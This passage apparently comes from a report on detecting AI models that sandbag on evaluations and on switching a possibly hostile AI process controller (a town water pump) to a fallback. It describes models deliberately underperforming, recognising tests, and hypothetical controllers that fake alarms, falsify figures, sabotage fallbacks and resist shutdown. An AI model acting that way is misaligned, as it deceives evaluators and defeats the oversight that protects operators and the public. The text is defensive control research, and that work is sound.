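The blue team judged one model in five correctly at first and two in five by the end. Cedar's imitation was so convincing that the team named Cedar as the only model anyone should deploy. The team made the opposite error with Yew, which was performing at its full ability but worse than the investigators expected from a model of its apparent size.

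Detectors that read the models' internal activity gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks. But double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the detectors enough to rely on them.

Training worked much better. The blue team showed a model one correct solution to a task, trained it repeatedly on that example, and measured how much its score rose. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but Taylor and colleagues found after the game that it would have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, far more than the 13 points Oak had been hiding. It also raised harmless Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training mainly for removing sandbagging, and consider it less reliable for detecting it.

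These results could be too pessimistic, because the red team trained its models to underperform directly, so the models did not need to write out a plan that someone might read. The results could also be too optimistic, since a model with a hidden trigger may be easier to restore than one that underperforms because of its own goals. Five models are also too few to give a reliable detection rate.

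### Looking for patterns in wrong answers

Other researchers look for mistakes that a genuinely weaker model wouldn't make. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a method from human examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and predicts

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 95 percent chance of passing a question of difficulty −2 and a 12 percent chance of passing one of difficulty 3. If it fails the easy question and passes the hard one, which should happen only 0.6 percent of the time, that is a small sign that something is wrong. Many such results together are strong evidence.

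Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the difficulties from the answers of up to 192 models to safety tests. They then instructed models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation, either on every question or only on some. With the limit set to flag 10 percent of normal models, the pattern test caught 90 to 97 percent of the runs with selective caution. It caught only 35 percent of those with uniform caution, because a model that changes on every question just looks like a different model. Comparing the model with its own past results caught 84 percent of the uniform cases, and the two tests together caught 94 to 97 percent of runs of every kind. But these models were following a simple instruction that changed how often they refused requests, and none had been trained to evade the tests.

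Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, studied how precisely a model can lower its own score. Frontier models told to score at 60 or 80 percent of their ability stayed near their normal level, and when given lower targets, they scored far below them. A small model trained for the purpose came within about 2 points of its targets, but on multiple-choice questions, up to 97 percent of its new mistakes were the same letter. Counting how often the model chose each letter would expose this, unless the adversary knew about the count and corrected for it. In another kind of task, the model's mistakes resembled those of a naturally weaker model.

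Scores below chance can also reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing produces 10 or fewer correct answers about once in 7,000 tries, so a model that scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Two frontier models in the study by Gan and colleagues dropped to about 1 percent when told to do very badly. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this test would miss them.

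Asking a model directly is unreliable even when it has nothing to hide. In *Did you lie?* (2026), one ordinary model falsely answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about whether it sandbagged, and a smaller one did so for 6 of 11. Three other ordinary models never falsely answered yes.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests work less well if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best.

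A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. Still, test recognition is a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on one frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

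### Using these results on a process controller

Some of the language-model tests can't be applied to a narrow controller that outputs only valve settings or pump speeds, because it doesn't pick multiple-choice answers or explain itself. The results are more relevant to general AI systems doing the same job, and to a controller that an outsider has trained to underperform.

The search for odd patterns may carry over best, with engineers comparing the controller's performance across days instead of across questions. Luo and colleagues' AI saved more energy in cool weather with light demand than when the equipment was near full capacity, which makes sense because equipment near its limit left fewer choices to improve. A pump controller that did very well in a heatwave but poorly on quiet spring days would deserve a closer look. Engineers can also compare the controller with its own past performance,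 if they measure it carefully when it enters service and allow for the pump's wear since then.

Training on a good example is harder to arrange, because the company would need the vendor's permission, a copy of the model and a simulator to run it in. Training may also improve a harmless controller, so a better score wouldn't prove that the original was holding back. The training wouldn't make a hostile controller safe either, because the controller may keep the same aims even when it works at full ability.

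A process controller could recognise a simulator by its unnaturally clean readings or by a clock that runs too fast. Comparisons made during ordinary operation are therefore probably more useful than a better acceptance test, because on a random day when the AI controls the real pump, there is no test for it to recognise.

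## Deciding when to switch

Comparing controllers during ordinary operation rarely proves that one is hostile. The operator is more likely to end up thinking there is perhaps a 1 percent chance that it is. Whether that is enough to take the controller out of service depends on how much harm would come from removing a trustworthy controller and how much from keeping a hostile one.

### How a small suspicion can justify a switchover

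Let p be the probability that the controller is hostile. Let C be the cost of switching away from a sound controller, including crew overtime, extra electricity and any lost service. Let L be the net loss that a switchover avoids if the controller is hostile. An operator who switches wastes C with probability 1 − p, and one who does not switch loses L with probability p. Switching is better when

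pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + L).

| L compared with C | Switch when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

Suppose a needless switchover costs a town $10,000, and leaving a hostile controller in charge would cost it $10 million more than switching. The operator should then switch when the probability that the controller is hostile exceeds about 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, the controller is probably sound, but the operator should still switch because the expected loss is $100,000 from staying and $9,900 from switching.

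The threshold in odds is C to L, here 1 to 1,000. An operator who starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that the controller is hostile therefore needs evidence about 10 times as likely from a hostile controller as from a sound one. The unusual log entry, which was 100 times as likely after sabotage, is more than enough to justify switching, but the 2 percent electricity shortfall is too weak because it was only five times as likely.

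If the fallback window leaves time, the operator can also check before switching. Suppose a crew can inspect the pump station for $500. If the inspection were always correct, checking first would cost much less than switching immediately. But if it misses one hostile controller in ten, there is a 0.1 percent chance that the operator leaves a hostile controller in charge after a clean result. That adds an expected loss of $10,000, which makes checking first slightly worse than switching immediately, so a check has to be very reliable to justify the delay.

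### Objections to a low threshold

Nobody knows p, C or L precisely. If L could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 times C, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent. A suspicion of 2 percent is above that whole range, so the operator can switch without more precise estimates of C and L. At 0.1 percent, the decision depends on the estimates, so they are worth improving.

The formula can also imply that an operator should switch before there is any evidence. If L were 100,000 times C, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000, and an operator whose initial estimate of the probability of hostility is 1 in 10,000 would already be above it. That operator should not give the controller this much power. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend restricting an AI system's permissions to the minimum it needs for its task. Doing this at the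 tank would reduce L and so raise the threshold, regardless of what made the controller dangerous.

A risky fallback raises the threshold too. If switching does the same harm whether or not the controller is hostile, C + L equals the full harm H that a hostile controller would do, so the threshold is C/H. Suppose the fallback has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that also does harm H. This risk adds 0.05H to C and 5 percentage points to the threshold, so a 1 percent suspicion no longer justifies switching. This may be true for the operator of a regional grid on a very hot day, but probably not for the owner of a water tank with reliable local control.

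Alarm fatigue is harder to put into the formula. If operators switch whenever their suspicion reaches 1 percent, as many as 99 switchovers in 100 will be needless. CISA and its partner agencies warn in joint guidance that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Suppose each needless switchover makes staff 1 percent less likely to act on the next alarm. After 100 of them, staff would act on only 37 percent of alarms. That 1 percent drop is invented, but C should include some allowance for alarm fatigue. Stix and colleagues have a similar worry that a vague policy definition of losing control could lead people to "cry wolf" over lesser incidents.

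A hostile controller could make this worse on purpose. It might start the pump at odd times, let staff switch to the fallback and find nothing wrong, then behave perfectly once they restore it. After a few rounds, managers might raise the threshold for switching or stop responding.

The company can keep a hostile controller from gaining by provoking alarms if it counts a switchover as a false alarm only when someone has found an innocent cause, such as a loose wire. It would keep unexplained switchovers on file as evidence. After three of these in a year, for example, it could keep the controller out of service until an outside engineer has reviewed it. Some harmless controllers will reach that limit by bad luck.

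### Handing over while the fallback can still recover

Engineers can set a switching rule without estimating p when they can measure the danger directly. The best-known method is Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to prove correct, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program runs first. If its answer is late or out of order, the system uses the slow program instead, so the final answer is always correct.

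A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. Simplex checks only whether a simpler controller could still recover after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller based on the well-understood control rules of the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

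Engineers call this broader approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts. A monitor checks for violations of safety limits, a backup controller continuously calculates a safe command, and decision logic selects which command reaches the equipment.

The decision logic has to switch to the backup before the process reaches its limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the process safe from there on. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the farthest the process could move in one time step.

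Suppose a small treatment tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The water can rise by 0.02 metres a minute, the fallback needs 5 minutes to take over, and the gauge may be wrong by 0.05 metres. The monitor should then switch at

1.1 − (0.02 × 5) − 0.05 = 0.95 metres.

The rate has to be the fastest the controller could cause, which may be well above the usual rate. If opening a second inlet would double the rate, the switching point drops to 0.85 metres. If the fallback is a worker who needs 45 minutes to arrive, the switching point drops to 0.15 metres. The controller could then hardly use the tank, so a process this fast needs an automatic fallback.

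The fallback takes over at 0.95 metres whether the cause is a stuck valve, a software error or sabotage, so the rule doesn't require proof of intent. The monitor needs a sensor independent of the controller, because the rule depends on accurate readings. If the controller can make the gauge read 30 centimetres low, the tank will overflow while the monitor's reading is 0.8 metres, and the switch will never happen.

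The decision logic and the fallback controller also need their own computer. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple fallback controller, and that the fallback always runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the safety guarantee holds only if the decision logic and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system crash can stop either one and remove the protection.

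*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a switching rule can only be as good as engineers' knowledge of what the fallback can recover from. The 0.95-metre figure holds only if the fallback works. If the controller has let the fallback's battery run flat, the fallback may be unable to recover from any water level. The monitor should therefore also switch when the battery falls below a safe charge or a backup copy fails its check, while the fallback can still take over.

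Like the float switch at the town's tank, Simplex does nothing about harm the controller causes while staying within the set limits. In those cases, operators still have to judge how likely the controller is to be hostile.

### Automatic limits, human judgement and staged loss of authority

A site can use several triggers together, since each leaves different gaps:

| Trigger | Most useful when | What a hostile controller might do |
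|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | Danger is fast and measurable | Cause slow damage within the limit |
| Human judgement | Evidence comes from many sources | Supply plausible explanations to delay a decision |
| Staged loss of authority | Suspicion builds slowly | Notice the early steps and strike before the last |
| Scheduled time on the fallback | Nobody suspects anything | Do its damage between the scheduled periods |

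An automatic limit acts within seconds, while a person might still be reading the alarm. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice. A person can consider evidence that no limit covers, such as a neighbour's telephone call or a technician's doubts about a repair. But people also hesitate, as OpenAI's three-week delay in 2026 showed.

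Responding in stages reduces the downsides of acting early. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) separate what an AI controller is capable of from what it has the authority to do. A "shield" can reject or change individual commands while the controller stays in charge. If that is not enough, or if the assumptions behind the controller's safety no longer hold, the system switches to the fallback.

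At the town's tank, staff might first limit the pump to between 200 and 400 cubic metres an hour. Suppose this costs $500 if the controller is sound and prevents $2 million of harm if it is hostile. The threshold for this step is then 0.025 percent, a quarter of the threshold for a full switchover. Once the limit is in place, a full switchover costs another $9,500 and prevents another $8 million of harm, so its threshold rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

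However, a hostile controller may recognise the first restriction as a sign that staff suspect it. Staff should therefore begin by removing its access to the fallback's settings, backups and battery charger. If the controller then attacks, the fallback is more likely to work.

Another way to avoid an abrupt change is to mix the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives each controller a weight and adjusts the weights as conditions change. This is less suitable for a hostile controller. If it has a weight of 0.3 and orders 600 cubic metres an hour while the fallback orders 300, the pump delivers

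0.3 × 600 + 0.7 × 300 = 390 cubic metres an hour.

With average use of 300, the water still rises by 18 centimetres an hour.

Engineers often set automatic limits from test results. Zheng and colleagues caution that such limits are useful evidence but do not formally guarantee safety. The limits may also be too loose if the controller recognised the tests.

### Switching on a schedule

Every trigger based on suspicion fails if nobody becomes suspicious. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs no detection. It relies on physical processes taking time to become dangerous, even when an attacker has complete control.

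A separate hardware timer regularly restarts the control computer, which reloads its software from memory that nobody can alter. For a short period after each restart, the computer has no outside connections, and a simple safety controller runs the process while the software calculates how long the process could stay safe under a fully hostile controller. This calculation allows for the next restart and for the safety controller to recover afterwards. The software sets the timer to the calculated interval, and nothing can change that setting until the next restart. If the process is too close to danger for any interval to be safe, the safety controller stays in charge and moves the process away from its limits. The researchers tested the method on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system.

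Suppose the water in the town's tank starts at 4 metres and has to stay between 2 and 6. At average use, a hostile controller could reach either limit in 3 hours and 20 minutes by stopping the pump or running it at full speed. If each handover takes up to 20 minutes, the fallback has to start taking over within 3 hours. If the water starts at 3 metres, the longest safe interval is 1 hour and 20 minutes. At 2.2 metres, no interval is safe, so the fallback keeps control until it has refilled the tank. The calculation also has to use the highest likely demand. If evening use reaches 450 cubic metres an hour, the 3 hours shrink to just under 2.

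A sound controller usually leaves the tank near 4 metres, so each period on the fallback can be short. Abdi and colleagues consider the loss of service negligible for slow processes such as heating. The loss is greater for processes that need constant fast correction, such as flight.

The guarantee assumes accurate sensor readings and a clean stored copy of the software, which an attacker can reach only through an outside connection. A misaligned AI model violates the assumption of a clean copy, because each restart loads the same hostile model. The timer can still keep the water within its limits if it hands control to a separate local computer instead of a fresh copy of the AI. But a hostile controller could wear out the pump between handovers.

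Regular reinstallation is more useful against an intruder who has altered the model. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) analyses secret takeovers as a game in which an attacker periodically takes complete control of a resource. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows who holds the resource until they make a move (*BG-FlipIn*, 2025). In a simple version, both sides move at regular intervals, and neither knows when the other will.

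Suppose a company reinstalls a verified copy of the controller every 30 days, and an intruder alters it once every 60 days. Each intrusion lasts 15 days on average before the next reinstallation, so the intruder has control for a quarter of the time. Reinstalling every 15 days reduces that to an eighth. But an intruder who knows the dates of a 30-day schedule can break in the day after each reinstallation and keep control for almost a month, so the company should keep the dates secret or choose them at random. This matters less with the safety timer at the tank, because the calculation already assumes that the controller causes as much harm as it can from the first minute.

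### What official guidance leaves to the operator

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners tells operators to set thresholds for returning from AI to non-AI systems, such as minimum levels of performance and safety for AI output. It also calls for failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, and for safety procedures that explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

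But the guidance is voluntary and gives no numbers or method for choosing the thresholds. It doesn't specify who should order the switch or how fast it has to happen, and it doesn't discuss an AI that is hiding hostility. A trigger based on poor performance would miss a controller that does its job well until it attacks, or one that falsifies the performance figures. Under the guidance, operators should compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones, but that rate is unknown for covert hostility.

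Two policy reports approach the decision from opposite ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a warning method from intelligence agencies. It lists seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of unintended goals in new situations
- gradual drift in behaviour

The levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.

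The institute reports that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, research or real use, but acknowledges that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The scale measures how widespread a behaviour is, so a plant manager can't use it to determine whether one pump is under attack, but it may help the manager choose a starting probability. Incidents elsewhere might lead an operator to raise that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, the operator could then switch on evidence that is twice as likely if the controller is hostile as if it is not, instead of needing evidence that is 10 times as likely. The unexplained electricity shortfall would then be enough to justify switching.

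Somani and colleagues at RAND focus on how people should respond to a warning. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend shared criteria for detection, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, and rapid, flexible containment measures. They also suggest that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

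The two proposals fit together reasonably well, since one supplies a scale and the other calls for agreed responses. Both are written mainly for governments and AI developers. An infrastructure operator could use the scale to rate news about its controller's model, but would still have to work out C and L for its own site.

### Who can order the switch

Who should order a switchover depends on how disruptive it would be. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes two kinds of response to large-scale incidents. Automatic "circuit breakers" suit accidents and are easy to reset. Against a hostile AI, he prefers steps that people authorise deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The more disruptive the step, the higher the level at which it must be authorised. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for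 widespread infrastructure shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much damage.

An operator often can't tell whether a failure is accidental or hostile in time to choose the right response. At the tank, combining the two responses avoids the need to choose. The monitor removes the controller's authority automatically, as a circuit breaker would, but nobody restores it until an investigation is complete. An ordinary Simplex system can return control once the process has recovered, which would give a hostile controller another chance to do harm.

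Gruetzemacher also argues that a circuit breaker should disconnect the AI if the breaker itself is compromised. At the tank, this means disconnecting the controller while the pump keeps running under local control.

When a person has to decide, the duty operator should be able to order a switchover alone if it is reversible and causes little disruption. Restoring the controller can require two people, including one who is not responsible for the AI's savings targets. For more disruptive steps, the operator may need a manager's approval, but there should be a default if the manager doesn't answer. For example, if the fallback window allows 15 minutes for the decision, the operator switches when that time runs out.

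Personal incentives can change the threshold for switching without anyone noticing. Suppose a needless switchover costs the company $10,000, but the operator fears blame that feels as bad as a $100,000 loss. That operator will wait until the controller seems about 1 percent likely to be hostile, instead of 0.1 percent. A written promise not to punish anyone who follows the rules and switches needlessly would help close this gap.

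The vendor should be able to advise on a switchover but not block it. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that state when AI features can be turned off and give the operator control over turning them off. They also say that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial control, which is a reason not to let a second AI decide alone whether to switch.

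### When other sites run the same controller

An alarm at one site can change the decision at every site that runs the same model. Suppose an alarm at one of a company's 400 pump stations raises the probability of hostility there to 1 percent, and engineers attribute half of that probability to a possible fault in the shared model and half to a possible local intruder. The probability at each of the other stations is then about 0.5 percent, five times the threshold for switching.

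If local control takes over automatically, the company should switch all 400 stations. If each station needs a crew and the company has only 20 crews, switching every station would leave most of them without anyone to run the pump. If this raises C to $200,000 a station, the threshold rises to about 2 percent, and switching every station is no longer justified. The company can still remove the controller's access to settings and backups everywhere, which needs no crews, and send its crews to the most important stations.

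Having many sites also makes clusters of false alarms normal. If each of the 400 stations raises one false alarm a year, the company will see about eight in an ordinary week. If the alarms are independent, there will be 15 or more in a week about once every year and a half, and 20 or more less than once a century. Even a larger cluster may have a shared innocent cause.

The outages of November 2026 show why it is useful to know how many outages occur in an ordinary week. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that a CISA team compared the week of the failures with the previous 52 and found only slightly more outages than usual. Rob Karas, who described the analysis, acknowledged that the air traffic and Microsoft failures were big events. A count of all outages can look normal even when several serious ones happen together, so a company should count serious alarms separately.

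Other companies may run the same model without knowing about the alarm. CISA and its partners say an AI vendor should disclose any sign that its system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The vendor has a commercial reason to wait until it is certain, so the operator should also tell a government response team directly. Such a team can connect incidents that look unrelated from a single site, as happened in Poland.

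If a warning prompts all operators to switch at once, the simultaneous switch can itself be dangerous. Stix and colleagues recommend assessing in advance how failures could spread between connected systems. On a power grid, dozens of operators changing control software in the same hour could disrupt one another, so neighbouring operators should agree on an order beforehand. The sites where a hostile controller could do the most harm would normally switch first, unless their fallbacks depend on a neighbour that has not yet switched.

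## Switching over and rehearsing the switch

Once a switchover is ordered, staff have to take control of the process from a controller that may resist. They should check the fallback before they cut the controller off, because otherwise the pump may be left with no controller.

### Checking the fallback first

Staff first lock the controller out of the fallback's settings, backups and battery charger so it cannot alter them after the check. At the town's pump station, a technician then disconnects the mains supply for a few minutes to see whether the battery carries the load, tries the hand switch, and compares the control program with the approved copy.

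Engineers usually compare programs by their hashes, which are short codes calculated from the whole file that almost certainly change if the file does. But a tampered-with computer could report the hash of the program it should be running. Reloading the program from an offline copy is safer, although it may erase the logs, as it did at the smaller Polish heating plant in 2025.

A fault shows when the battery voltage collapses or the codes differ. The check can also fail by taking too long, so the site should rank its fallbacks in advance and give each check a time limit, such as 15 minutes. If local control hasn't passed its check by then, the crew moves on to the hand switch.

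### Withdrawing authority on every path

Telling the controller to stop is not enough. An AI agent is a model plus the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a stop instruction does little if the agent can keep using those tools. Isolating one machine may not be enough either. At a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, participants warned that an agent with access to several connected services could keep operating through the others, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

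Staff should therefore block commands where they arrive. At the tank, that means closing at least five paths:

| Path | How staff close it | Sign that it is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pump commands | Turn a key at the station from "remote" to "local" | The pump obeys a test command from the control room |
| Changes to station settings | Disable the controller's account at the station | A setting no longer matches the printed copy |
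| Telemetry server | Remove the controller's permission to write | The screen and the independent float disagree |
| Vendor's maintenance link | Unplug the modem | The phone company still records traffic |
| Work orders | Telephone the contractors | A technician arrives whom nobody sent |

A technician can test the first two by sending a harmless command with the controller's own credentials and checking that the station rejects it, as it should. Automatic stops need a manual backup too. When an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions in September 2026, the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

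### Cancelling commands that are already waiting

A controller's commands may still run after it has lost access. The telemetry server might hold an order to stop the pump at 3 a.m., or a second AI agent might be halfway through a task the controller gave it. If staff miss such a command, the pump will stop or start hours later with no matching entry in the fallback's log.

Searching every queue is slow and easy to get wrong, so a better design has the station accept only commands signed with a current digital key. When staff change the key at the station, every command signed with the old one becomes invalid, wherever it is waiting. A schedule already stored in the station computer needs no new signature, so staff have to clear it separately. Changing the key also doesn't stop a contractor who already has a work order.

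In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky further proposes that the credentials of agents on broadband networks expire at a set time, and that any task an agent delegates inherit the same limits. If credentials last one hour and the controller cannot renew them itself, even an access path that staff overlooked would close within the hour.

### Transferring the pump without a jump

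The fallback may want a very different pump speed from the one the controller last ordered. The station's local rule is

inflow = 300 + 200 × (target − measured level).

If the AI has been pumping 300 cubic metres an hour with the tank at 3.2 metres, the rule with its usual target of 4 metres orders 460. In a pipe 30 centimetres wide, the extra 160 cubic metres an hour makes the water move 0.63 metres a second faster. A sudden change of speed sends a pressure wave down the pipe of roughly

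water density × wave speed × change in water speed = 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.63 ≈ 630,000 pascals,

or about 6 bar. That is more than the 5 bar needed to lift the water 50 metres, and it could burst an old pipe. The full surge occurs only if the pump speeds up before the wave has travelled to the tank and back, which takes about 4 seconds in a pipe 2 kilometres long.

Control engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the fallback starts from the current flow. Here the station sets its target to 3.2 metres, so that the rule gives exactly 300, and then raises the target by 20 centimetres an hour until it reaches 4 metres.

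This method has a flaw when the controller is hostile, because the controller sets the flow that the fallback starts from. If its last command was 600 cubic metres an hour and the tank is at 5.2 metres, matching that flow requires a target of 6.7 metres, higher than the tank's walls. The level would reach the float switch at 5.5 metres in half an hour. The station should therefore cap the starting target, perhaps at 4.5 metres. The rule then gives a flow of 160 cubic metres an hour, and the pump can slow over a minute or so to avoid a surge.

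Many conventional control programs also add up past errors, which causes another kind of jump. Suppose the program adds 20 cubic metres an hour of flow for every metre-hour of error, and the AI has kept the tank a metre too low for 48 hours. A standby program that has been adding up the error all that time will call for an extra 960 cubic metres an hour, well beyond what the pump can deliver. At the switch, the pump will go straight to full speed, and it will keep running after the tank has reached its target. Engineers prevent this by making the program adjust its sum to match the current flow while another controller is in charge.

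Staff then check the result with sensors that the controller cannot reach. They can use the fallback to raise the pump's flow by 60 cubic metres an hour. The power-draw sensor should react within seconds, and after ten minutes the float should be 2 centimetres higher than it would otherwise have been. If nothing changes, the fallback isn't driving the pump. If the pump keeps swinging between two speeds, the old controller may still be sending commands.

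### Keeping the fallback out of reach

Most of this is possible only if engineers prepared for it before anyone became suspicious. Guidance from Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), requires organisations to build physical isolation points into their vital systems, with no connection or shared infrastructure between those systems and the rest. The centre calls physical isolation the most effective protection, but expects that some work will have to be done manually again.

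A backup control program kept in a safe can still depend on outside systems. Through its CI Fortify initiative, CISA asks operators to look for recovery procedures that need a licensing server or a connection to the business network, according to Crowell's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. At the tank, a technician could check for this by loading the backup copy on a laptop with no network connection and seeing whether it starts. SecurityWeek describes the initiative's goal as delivering essential services for weeks or months in isolation, far longer than most switchover plans assume.

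The fallback's accounts should be on a separate system, so that no password the AI knows opens both. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (NIST, 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles that apply to the AI's own accounts. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

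These principles matter for switchover because disabling an account that the AI shares with the night shift also locks out the operators. But they cover identity, and a controller with perfectly managed credentials can still wear out a pump with commands it is allowed to give. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

Hardware can limit the damage that permitted commands do. A relay that requires two hours between pump starts would hold the pump to 12 starts a day, whatever commands the controller sends. But at average use the tank could drop by up to 1.2 metres before the pump can start again, so the relay needs a manual override for fires.

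People should control the fallback's maintenance schedule. The AI can suggest extra work on the battery, but it should not be able to postpone a test or choose the technician.

### A running standby or a cold one

A running standby continuously receives live readings and calculates commands, ready to take over, while a cold standby stays switched off and disconnected until someone needs it.

| | Running standby | Cold standby |
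|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | Seconds | Perhaps 3 hours to fetch, load and check |
| Contact with the controller | Usually shares readings and a network | None while disconnected |
| When a fault shows | Usually the same day | At the next test |
| Likely surprise | It holds the same corrupted data | Its settings are out of date |

The risk from hidden faults in a cold standby depends on how often staff test it. If the standby breaks about once in ten years and staff test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the standby is unavailable about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to 0.4 percent.

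A running standby suits fast processes best. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. But a fast switch helps little if the standby shares the fault. In 2003, FirstEnergy's standby server took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else.

A site that can afford both a running standby and a cold copy should use them in sequence. The standby takes over within seconds, and a crew installs the cold copy during the next three hours. Staff have to trust the exposed standby for only those three hours, while someone watches the float.

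### Whether people can take over

Being able to switch off an AI does not mean that an organisation can work without it. The Mail & Guardian opinion article *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* calls the first ability human override and the second operational fallback. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

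Aviation offers some of the best evidence on which skills fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in 2014 in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their aircraft-handling skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If water operators are similar, they will remember how to work a valve but may struggle to recognise a faulty gauge reading, the more important skill against a hostile controller.

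The time people need to take over also varies widely. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulator needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. Those times don't apply to control rooms, which work on longer timescales, but the plan should still allow for the slowest person.

In March 2019, ransomware locked computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. Many plants switched to manual operation with pen and paper, and some retired workers came back to help. About a week later, the company reported that most of its extruded-products business, the part hit hardest, was running at 70 to 80 percent of normal output, though one unit, which makes building systems, was still almost at a standstill. The company estimated the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner. This recovery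 is encouraging, but ransomware is obvious once it locks the computers, so the staff knew at once that they needed to work without them. An aluminium plant can also deliver late, which a waterworks cannot do.

Managers tend to be more confident than the people who would have to run the plant by hand. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports a survey by SANS, a security training organisation. Every security chief who answered expected their plant to keep running if its office network was completely compromised, and 62 percent expected to do this by switching temporarily to manual control. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent didn't know. SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller. Losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response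 or create severe operational risk, according to 68 percent of respondents.

Manual control takes more people than planners might expect. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a pump station around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A company with 400 stations would need 1,680 people. If it used manual control only at its 20 most important stations and automatic local control elsewhere, it would need 84. Giving each of them one manual shift per quarter to stay in practice would take 336 shifts a year, so some station would be running by hand on most days.

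### A drill that a sceptic would accept

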